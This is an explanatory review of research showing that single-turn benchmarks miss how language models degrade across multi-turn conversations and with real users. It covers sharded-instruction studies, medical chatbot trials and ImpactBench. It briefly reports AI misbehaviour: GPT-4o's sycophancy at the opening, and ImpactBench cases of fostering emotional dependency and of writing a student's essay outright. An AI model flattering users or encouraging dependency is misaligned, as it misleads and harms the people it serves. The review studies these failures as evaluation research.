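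OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems of behaviour and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

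## What changes when a conversation has several turns

People often begin with an incomplete request and add details over several messages. Most tests of ability supply every detail at once, so they can't show whether a model combines details that arrive separately or recovers from an early mistake. Tests of coding and maths therefore have a flaw similar to OpenAI's failure to allow for how conversations develop.

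### One request, delivered in five ways

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, turned existing single-turn benchmarks into conversations. They split each instruction into pieces called shards, which together carry the same information. The first shard states the general goal, and each later shard adds one detail. They used GPT-4o to draft the shards, then checked and edited them by hand. They kept an instruction only if models given its shards as a list scored at least 80% as high as they did on the original text, even when the later shards were shuffled.

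Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It sees all the shards, picks the one that best fits the conversation so far and rewords it as a message, revealing at most one per turn. Nobody tells the tested model that more details are coming. A classifier decides whether each reply attempts an answer, and attempts are scored with the benchmark's usual rule. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. A wrong early answer therefore does not directly lower the model's score, and the model often gets several chances.

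Laban and colleagues compared five ways of delivering the same information:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message |
| CONCAT | All the shards as a bulleted list in one message |
| SHARDED | One shard per message |
| RECAP | A SHARDED conversation, then a final message repeating every shard |
| SNOWBALL | One new shard per message, together with all the earlier ones |

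CONCAT makes it possible to split the total loss into two parts:

$$\text{FULL}-\text{SHARDED}=(\text{FULL}-\text{CONCAT})+(\text{CONCAT}-\text{SHARDED}).$$

FULL minus CONCAT is the cost of rewording the instruction. CONCAT minus SHARDED is the cost of spreading it over several turns.

### A worked example

In one problem from GSM8K, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Suppose the simulated user reveals the shards in this order:

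1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, the problem looks complete, and a model that answers will say $60/20=3$ hours. The fifth message changes the rate. Eight snowballs melt every hour, so the pile grows by only 12 an hour, and the right answer is

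$$\frac{60}{20-8}=5\text{ hours}.$$

A model that restarts the calculation gets 5 hours, but one that tries to repair its earlier answer might reason that 24 snowballs melt during the 3 hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. That is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time. In the FULL condition, the model reads about the melting before it answers, so it has no wrong figure to repair.

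### How far scores fell

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 instructions from six tasks. They ran each combination of model, instruction and condition ten times, simulating more than 200,000 conversations in total.

They summarise the result as a fall from about 90% to 65%. They also report an average loss of 39% relative to each model's FULL score, which is considerably larger, since a fall from 90 to 65 is a loss of 28%. Their detailed results match the 39%. Simple averages over the models give:

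| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Writing database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calling software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Grade-school maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captioning tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarising documents (13 models) | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Models kept about 95% of their FULL performance in CONCAT, so rewording explains little of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. When Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight shards, even two shards were enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable.

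On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 in FULL, 90.9 in CONCAT and 59.1 in SHARDED. RECAP, which repeats all the shards at the end of a SHARDED conversation, raised the score to 76.6. The final RECAP message contains everything in a CONCAT message, yet the score was 14 points lower than in CONCAT, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering the score. SNOWBALL, which a real product could use because it doesn't require knowing which message is the last, reached only 65.3.

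### Aptitude and unreliability

The average score hides whether a model has lost the ability to solve a problem or solves it less consistently. Laban and colleagues therefore calculate three quantities from the scores $S_1,\dots,S_N$ of $N$ runs on the same instruction, each between 0 and 100:

$$\bar P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i,\qquad A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

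$\bar P$ is average performance, $A$ is aptitude (how well the model does in its better runs), and $U$ is unreliability (the gap between its better and worse runs). Each quantity is then averaged over the instructions.

Suppose a model always solves six problems out of ten and never solves the other four. Its average and aptitude are both 60, and its unreliability is 0. If it instead solves each problem in six runs out of ten, its average is still 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

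From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lost reliability, but their measures exaggerate this on tasks with right or wrong answers. Aptitude is the 90th percentile score, and with ten runs, two successes are enough to make it 100. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 100% to 20%, its aptitude stays at 100 and the whole loss appears as unreliability. The result is good evidence that models can still solve most of these problems some of the time, but it doesn't explain why they usually fail.

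Random sampling explains only part of the unreliability. Setting the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability in FULL from 17.8 to 2.8, but in SHARDED it stayed at about 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Models can still give different replies at temperature 0, and a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Causes and limits of the simulation

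The transcripts suggested four causes to Laban and colleagues:

- **Answering too early.** In coding and maths, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.
- **Building on wrong attempts.** Models kept adding to earlier answers. Even their correct programs were 27% longer in SHARDED than in FULL.
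- **Neglecting the middle.** In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for documents from the second and third turns.
- **Writing too much.** On five of the six tasks, runs with the shortest replies scored 10–50% higher than runs with the longest. Long replies tend to contain more assumptions.

These are correlations, since the figures for early and late answers come from different instructions. A vague opening might both make a model more likely to guess and make the problem harder.

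Simulation errors can't explain the drop. Laban and colleagues checked a sample of conversations by hand. The simulated user, the classifier or the answer extractor made errors in fewer than 5% of them, and those errors hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of the conversations.

Generated conversations can still mislabel what a model needs to know. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a similar set built to test whether models recognise an incomplete request. Eight people checked the set and found that the generator had repeatedly listed as essential details that only confirmed what anyone would assume. After repairs and removals, 423 of the 504 conversations remained. An unrepaired test would have penalised models for answering early when they already knew enough. Laban and colleagues' scoring avoids this problem because a correct early answer counts as a success.

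It is harder to judge how well the results represent real use. The simulated user always supplies every detail, never changes the goal and never gives up. Laban and colleagues think these simplifications lead them to underestimate the problem. But the simulated user also never points out a mistake. A person who reads "3 hours" might reply that the model has forgotten about melting, which is easier for the model to act on than a new fact with no comment. So the true loss could be smaller or larger than they estimate, and only experiments with real users can show which.

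### Conversations in which every message is complete

In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses with a different design. They took open-ended requests from AlpacaEval and put related exchanges before each one, for up to eight user messages in all. In one example, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays and then asks for a commentator's description of the winning play in a championship. Every message makes sense on its own. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, so all the tested models received the same history.

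A grader then compared the tested model's final reply with GPT-4's reply to the same request without the conversation. The ordinary AlpacaEval score uses the same comparison without any history, so the two win rates are comparable. Graf and colleagues also had the grader compare two replies from each model to the same request, one given after a conversation and one without it. A win rate below 50% for the reply with history means the model did better without it.

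| Model | Win rate against GPT-4, single turn | Win rate against GPT-4, after a conversation | Win rate against its own single-turn reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |

GPT-5 Chat lost 5.0 points against GPT-4, and GPT-5.2 lost 1.4. Each score comes from one run, so differences of a point or two could be noise. The direct comparisons in the last column suggest a somewhat larger effect. GPT-4.1 lost only 0.9 points against GPT-4, but the grader preferred its single-turn reply more than half the time. If both replies are better than GPT-4's, comparing them with GPT-4's can't show that one is worse than the other. Reply length may also explain part of the contrast, because only the win rates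 against GPT-4 correct for it.

The two experiments measure different difficulties. In SHARDED, the model has to assemble one request from several messages while its own earlier guesses remain in the conversation. In *TURNWISE*, the final message contains the whole request, so a model could ignore the history, which is at worst a distraction, and still answer well. The scoring also differs, since a wrong database query scores zero in SHARDED but a slightly worse essay may still win in *TURNWISE*.

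One of Laban and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence German document, which the simulated user supplied two sentences at a time. Neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences added to the translation without changing the earlier part, so the models had no wrong assumption to undo. A conversation with many turns isn't necessarily hard, but the losses are large when later messages change the correct answer.

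### A training gain that the single-turn score missed

Even the milder *TURNWISE* test can detect an improvement that a single-turn test misses. Graf and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it further on 10,000 synthetic conversations. After a conversation, its win rate against GPT-4's replies rose from 10.0 to 24.1, while the matching single-turn win rate rose only from 23.9 to 25.1.

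Some of the improvement came from extra chat data of any kind. When Graf and colleagues cut each conversation in a similar training set to its first exchange, the multi-turn score still rose from 10.0 to 16.9, compared with 20.7 for the uncut set. Conversations with at most two user messages also produced 20.7, so the improvement didn't depend on long examples.

The training lowered the model's scores on other single-turn tests. Its score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, fell from 81.3 to 76.7, and its MMLU score fell from 66.7 to 61.4. Adding multi-turn data during preference tuning avoided most of these drops, but 10,000 conversations added this way raised the multi-turn score by only 1.7 points. A mixture of 20,000 conversations from two sources raised it by 6.0 points.

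### Do the model's own replies cause the loss?

Researchers disagree about why models do so much worse in SHARDED conversations. One explanation is that a model's earlier replies become part of its next prompt, so it continues from its own mistakes.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested how much conversation history matters by removing parts of it from real chats. Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 compared it with a reply based on the full history. One-sentence summaries of the assistant's earlier replies often worked better than the full text. Removing those replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and removing the whole history lowered it substantially. The history was often unnecessary because 36.4% of the later user messages made sense on their own.

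Huang and colleagues also looked for cases where an error or habit from an earlier reply carried over into a later one. In one chat, the user asked for code that mapped data with one method, then asked for a different method, but the model kept a setting that suited only the first. A language-model grader found such problems in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies, or 14.3%. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared every time. Length alone therefore doesn't cause it. The perfect result is unsurprising, though, because a model can't carry over an error from a reply that has been removed.

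Removing the assistant's replies also recovered part of the lost accuracy on sharded maths problems. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on all six of Laban and colleagues' tasks. They replayed 2,973 SHARDED conversations with the same user messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged.", and had the model write a new final reply. The average score rose by 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7, which is only about a seventh of the average 18.6-point gap between FULL and SHARDED.

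The average effect was small, but the effects on individual tasks were large in both directions. The change raised scores on tool calls by 22.3 points and lowered scores on coding by 13.3 points, perhaps because earlier replies in coding contain useful work. On right-or-wrong tasks, it turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. The experiment may also underestimate the harm that bad replies do, because some user messages answer a question the model asked and are harder to understand without it.

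Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the SHARDED score was well below the FULL score. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement raised the score, though most replacements changed nothing. Regenerating a conversation can raise its score by luck, so they also ran 219 replacements with Qwen3-14B alongside reruns that left the reply unchanged. The replacements scored 8.5 points higher on average. Bad replies cause some failures, but deleting them all is generally a poor remedy.

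Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, developed a more selective repair. They treat each user message as a constraint on what the user wants. Suppose someone asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. The right flight is then impossible to find, however well the assistant handles later messages. When the user rejects a proposal, the method estimates the probability $b(x)$ that each possible option $x$ was the one the user wanted. The probability that constraint $i$ is wrong is

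$$c_i=\sum_x b(x)\,[1-\tilde\ell_i(x)],$$

where $\tilde\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the recorded constraint allows $x$ and 0 if it excludes it. If flights after 6 p.m. have a combined probability of 0.7, the mistaken constraint scores 0.7. Depending on the score, the system keeps the constraint, checks it with the user or deletes it. In free-form conversations, this reduced the extra turns needed to recover by 46–79% compared with the best alternative. The result shows that finding the misreading helps, though it doesn't reveal how many failures in ordinary chats start this way.

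### Does the model misunderstand what the user wants?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models remain capable but misread the user. They write the probability of a response $R$ after a conversation $C$ as

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C),$$

where $I$ is a possible intention. $P(R\mid I)$ describes how well the model carries out a clear request, and $P(I\mid C)$ how well it works out what the request is. Liu and colleagues believe that conversation damages only the latter. Faced with a vague user, a model assumes what an average user would want.

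Liu and colleagues propose a mediator, a separate model call that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The mediator uses rules that another model call derived by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's average on four tasks rose from 48.5 to 72.6. Liu and colleagues report a FULL average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2, although their four task scores average 91.1. By either figure, the mediator recovered a little over half of the loss. For GPT-4o-mini, it raised the average from 53.6 to 73.9, while summarising the conversation gave 54.7 and a memory system gave 56.5.

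The mediator clearly works, but the experiment doesn't show that misunderstood intentions are the cause. The assistant no longer sees its own earlier replies, and that could be why it improves. One of the mediator's rules is to ignore what the assistant said. Liu and colleagues also argue that users leave out information that no model could recover without knowing their habits. That may often be true in real life, but it can't explain these results. By the last turn of a SHARDED conversation, the user has supplied every necessary fact, and models do well when they receive the same facts in a list.

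### Can training close the gap?

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, start from the fact that a model can usually solve the problem when it receives the shards in one message. They use this ability to train the same model in two stages:

1. The model learns from example conversations to wait or ask for missing details, and to answer only when it has enough information.
2. The model processes the same final answer twice, once after a CONCAT list and once after a conversation containing its own replies. Training moves its token probabilities after the conversation towards those after the list.

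They measure success by the share of the original gap that training closes:

$$R=\frac{\text{SHARDED after}-\text{SHARDED before}}{\text{CONCAT before}-\text{SHARDED before}}.$$

Phi-4's score on sharded maths rose from 61.2 to 82.4. Its original CONCAT score was 89.4, so the rise closed 21.2 points of a 28.2-point gap, giving $R=21.2/28.2$, or 75%. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, $R$ ranged from 75% to 100%. Prompts that told the models to wait helped little or made matters worse.

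Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 71.5 on CONCAT and 44.7 on SHARDED. The waiting stage alone raised its SHARDED score to 55.6, and both stages together raised it to 71.7. Learning not to guess therefore closed about 40% of the gap between the two original scores. Closing the rest required the model to get better at using information from a conversation.

The success of training is strong evidence that spreading information over several messages does not have to cause the loss. It is weaker evidence of what did cause it. A model that waits writes fewer wrong replies and may also understand the request better, so the result is compatible with both other explanations. Together with the RECAP result, the experiments suggest that early guesses cause part of the loss and that models are also poor at combining scattered details.

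After training, the smallest model's CONCAT score also fell from 60.2 to 52.6. The simulated user was cooperative throughout training and testing, except in a small extra test, where the trained Llama-3.1-8B coped about equally well with users who gave a false figure and later corrected it. On tool calls, two trained models scored higher in SHARDED than their original versions had in CONCAT. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models learning the required answer format during training, so some of the gain is unrelated to conversation.

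### Results for newer models

Two studies from September 2026 measured more recent models. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna still lost 13.7 points from FULL to SHARDED and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Luna's loss was the smallest of the five models, and Grok had the highest FULL score.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents before each reply. They split 750 questions into shards and tested ten models with seven search methods. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer. The average score fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7%. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

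Their results also show why testers need the CONCAT condition. With the BM25 keyword search method, quality fell by 6.5 points from FULL to SHARDED. Rewording the question lowered it by 11.7 points, because the search found fewer of the right documents, and spreading the shards over several turns then raised it by 5.2 points, because every turn brought another search. A tester who compared only FULL with SHARDED would have blamed the conversation for a loss caused by the rewording. However, across the search methods, answers in SHARDED scored 11.6 points lower even when both versions of a question had retrieved all the necessary documents.

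Some models lost more points than others, enough to change which one looked better. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma-4-31B on complete questions, but the two were about level in SHARDED. Gemma lost only 0.7 points on average, although its unreliability nearly doubled. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both conditions but lost 5.4 points.

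## What is missed without the user and the user's circumstances

In a SHARDED conversation, the missing details all concern the task, and once the model has them there is usually a correct answer. Many everyday questions, however, have no good answer until the model knows something about the person asking. For example, coffee may be fine for most people but a bad idea for someone with high blood pressure. In an isolated test, neither the model nor the grader knows who is asking.

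### Questions with no single good answer

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, examined 3,580 queries from five datasets used to benchmark language models. GPT-4o labelled 76% of the queries open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete (lacking essential information). A query could have more than one label. For example, "What is the best team in the league?" is both subjective and incomplete. Only 27% called for a short, specific answer. An open-ended query can still be clear enough to answer, so the 76% figure overstates the problem of missing context. Three language models all classified 1,881 of the queries, or 53%, as needing more context.

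Malaviya and colleagues supply that context as follow-up questions with answers. In one query, a user who is about to make pumpkin pie for the first time asks for help. The follow-up questions include:

- Do you have any dietary restrictions? (none, gluten-free, dairy-free, vegan or low-sugar)
- How many servings are you planning to make? (4–6, 8–10 or at least 12)
- How much time do you have for baking? (under an hour, one to two hours, or more)

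For each query, language models wrote roughly nine questions about the user, along with possible answers. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that together the answers described a consistent user, such as a vegan with an hour to spare. A classic recipe with eggs and cream would be useless to that user but could be ideal for another. People who checked a sample considered 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

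Judges then compared replies from pairs of models in three settings. The table shows how often each model in one pair won. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Who saw the context | Human judges: GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Language-model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Judges only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Models and judges | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

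Language-model judges changed their preference once they saw the context, but human judges favoured GPT-4o only when the models also saw it and could adapt their replies. Adapting to a described user is a different skill from writing a good general reply, so the reversal does not mean that the first result was wrong. The human results come from at most 100 queries per setting, and Gemini's initial 9-point lead could easily be due to chance.

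Context made judges agree with one another more often, by 3 to 11 points for language-model judges and 3 to 9 points for people, though only one of the six human increases was statistically significant. Judges also cited style and other surface features less often as their reason. However, few users volunteer nine facts about themselves, so the third setting measures how well a model uses a full description, not how well it handles a typical request. It also can't show whether the model would have asked about dietary restrictions.

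When a model has no information about the user, its reply may still suit some people better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's default replies were to different kinds of people. The ratings were higher for users from Western cultures, those with high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is weak.

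### The same advice for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, compared safety grades for the same replies with and without information about the user. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several risks at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then graded the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for one of the profiled clients.

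Replies that scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. The generic score was therefore roughly right for people with few problems but too high for those whom bad advice could hurt most.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close this gap by describing their situation. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question, choosing either facts that users said they would be likely to mention or facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither kind fully closed the gap.

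The size of the gap is uncertain because no human ratings confirmed o3's grades. A grader that has just read about debt and illness might mark down almost any advice. The direction of the gap is more believable, because advice such as putting savings into a house deposit is riskier for someone who may soon need the money.

### Members of the public using medical chatbots

Real users also decide what to tell a model and what to do with its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of both in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, first released as a preprint in 2025. Raman and colleagues used this trial to estimate the gap between benchmark scores and performance in use.

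The study had 1,298 UK participants in four arms. Participants in three arms used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searched the internet before replying. Those in the control arm used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the correct action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each arm produced 600 responses.

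The models did well when they received the whole scenario and had to answer the questions themselves:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one to a participant | Chose the correct action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the correct action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the correct action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

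Accuracy in identifying conditions fell in two stages. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. Second, participants often failed to use a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

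Small differences in wording could also matter. Two users described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the fall in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, so a model that named several had an advantage over a participant who named one. The scoring can't explain why the control group did better, because its members answered under the same rule.

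Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the medical conditions in their study, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did in the study. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

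Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real participants would do. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, choosing the correct action in 57.3% of them and a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the human results. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the correct action either every time or never. Their scores on conditions showed no relationship to those of real participants. Ten scenarios per model are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the difference between the simulated and human averages is large.

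The participants imagined symptoms rather than experiencing them. The study took place between August and October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a model's score alone can't replace a test with users than evidence of how well today's chatbots perform.

Users with medical training do not always benefit from a model either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, even though the model did well on its own.

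### Benchmark questions answered by a person and a model together

On other tasks, people do benefit from a chatbot. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave participants 396 MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral scenarios. Participants had to chat with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B before answering, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Some tried each question alone first, while others started with the model. The published dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

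Among participants who first answered on their own, the model helped correct 54% of wrong answers, and only 10% of correct answers became wrong. Differences in study design may explain why this seems to contradict the medical study. *ChatBench* compared participants with their own unaided answers, whereas the medical study used a control group that could search the internet. *ChatBench* participants also had the full question in front of them and could copy it into the chat, while the medical participants had to decide which symptoms to mention.

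Chang and colleagues scored the models alone in two ways. When the models could answer only with a letter, their accuracy differed by an average of 21 points from that of users working with them. When the models answered freely and GPT-4o extracted the answer, the difference was 10 points. A more natural answer format therefore about halved the difference without adding users to the test.

The remaining difference was large enough to affect a choice between models. With free answers and no user involved, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. Its lead was 9 points when participants went straight to the model and 5 points when they tried the question first. A company might accept a 5-point loss in accuracy to run a much smaller model on a phone, but not a 25-point loss.

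Chang and colleagues looked into why participants ended up wrong in over 300 conversations about questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. Participants had often asked a related but vaguer question, leaving out facts needed for the calculation. But participants also compensated for some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's, by recognising faulty reasoning.

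A benchmark effectively simulates a user who copies the question to the model and accepts its answer. Only 34% of the users' conversations followed this pattern. Across individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and its accuracy with users was about 0.45. If the two had differed only because of sampling noise, the correlation would have been at least 0.88.

### What alignment benchmarks score

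Users can reject a bad answer only if they have some way to recognise it. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 well-known benchmarks to see whether any of them gave models credit for helping with this. Two trained coders read each benchmark's paper and documentation and scored it on eight dimensions: 0 if the benchmark did not measure the property, 1 if it did so partly or incidentally, and 2 if it measured the property explicitly. Counting their scores gives:

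| Dimension | Benchmarks scoring 1 or 2 | Benchmarks scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying an incomplete request | 6 | 1 |
| Letting the user steer how the model works | 1 | 0 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | 7 | 4 |
| Building a shared understanding | 6 | 2 |
| Sharing the work of correcting misunderstandings | 2 | 1 |
| Adapting to the particular user | 2 | 1 |
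| Reflecting real workflows, rules and oversight | 11 | 1 |

The audit rates benchmarks on what they score, not on how models perform. A benchmark with a zero for checking answers gives a model no marks for citing a source or admitting doubt, though models may still do both. Benchmarks with realistic questions could still rate poorly. WildBench draws its tasks from over a million real chats but marks only the final reply, and it scored zero on six dimensions.

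The audit is part of a position paper and covers benchmarks chosen for their relevance to the paper's argument. Its finding that no benchmark earned credit for checking answers also depends on a strict definition. One coder initially gave partial credit to HELM, a broad suite of tests, because it includes measures of explanation. The coders settled on zero because those measures serve researchers, not users. Under a more generous definition, the finding would be that almost no benchmarks earned credit.

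The paper's 180-transcript experiment shows why the missing scores might matter. Each of the three models answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, and 12 of the questions were incomplete. One prompt instructed the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. This greatly raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for such help but left GPT-4o's unchanged. On the incomplete questions, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.25 out of 2 with no added prompt and 0.50 with this one.

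Each average covers only 12 questions, so Llama's fall could be chance, but Claude's rise is far too large for that. GPT-4o's flat result is harder to interpret, because the paper prints an illustrative conversation, separate from the experiment, in which GPT-4o follows the same kind of prompt and gives its confidence, its assumptions and several checks. The flat result may therefore depend on details of the set-up. The experiment also had no users, so it can't show whether the added text would help anyone catch a mistake.

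### ImpactBench

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, try to score effects on users more directly. Each of their 809 metrics describes one observable behaviour, which may be beneficial, such as guiding a student towards a solution, or harmful, such as making the user emotionally dependent. A language model wrote three situations for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. Running ten models through all of them gave $809\times6\times10=48{,}540$ simulated conversations. Another language model played the user, and a third judged whether the behaviour occurred.

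The models showed the beneficial behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they showed 45.9% of the beneficial behaviours and avoided 16.3% of the harmful ones. The best and worst models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding harm, compared with 15.9 points on beneficial behaviour.

Some failures appeared only after several turns, so a test of the first reply would have missed them. In one conversation, a model began by asking for a student's own ideas but eventually supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. In another, it offered a balanced way to think about a job offer, but when the user pressed for a definite answer, it told them to decline.

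MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes its scores as results of a stress test, not estimates of how often the tested behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the simulated user has a hidden goal of drawing out the failure. This design also makes it risky to conclude that models are better at helping than at avoiding harm, because the tests for harm may have been harder.

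An external panel gave 297 ratings on 18 of the metrics. Its majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. But the experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured on a scale similar to kappa, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the metric. A majority can match the judge even when the experts are divided over what the behaviour is, so the 83.3% match is weak evidence that the metrics are well defined. The panel considered the examples adequate in 60.6% of assessments, and MIT Media Lab has since refined some of the disputed metrics.

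### Whether a simulated user can stand in for a person

In a separate check, 81.4% of sampled ImpactBench conversations seemed realistic to internal experts. A conversation with a simulated user can look realistic and still lead to a different result from one with a person, so a better check is to give people and simulators the same task. Two studies did this with τ-bench, in which one model acts as a customer service agent and another plays the customer. The agent must follow company rules and make the right changes to a database.

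Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 user simulators. GPT-5.2, the agent throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

The simulators were easier customers. They gave more details at once, complained less and were more polite. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. For each such habit, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

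$$\text{similarity}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

Rates of 1.0% and 29.0% give a similarity of 6.7 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues combine measures of behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent into one index. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour did worse than the best general models. In a small test, a prompt designed to correct simulators' known faults made some habits more human but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

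People also judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. Some of these judgments were probably wrong, since a customer can leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong record. But the automatic score gives no credit for a valid alternative solution.

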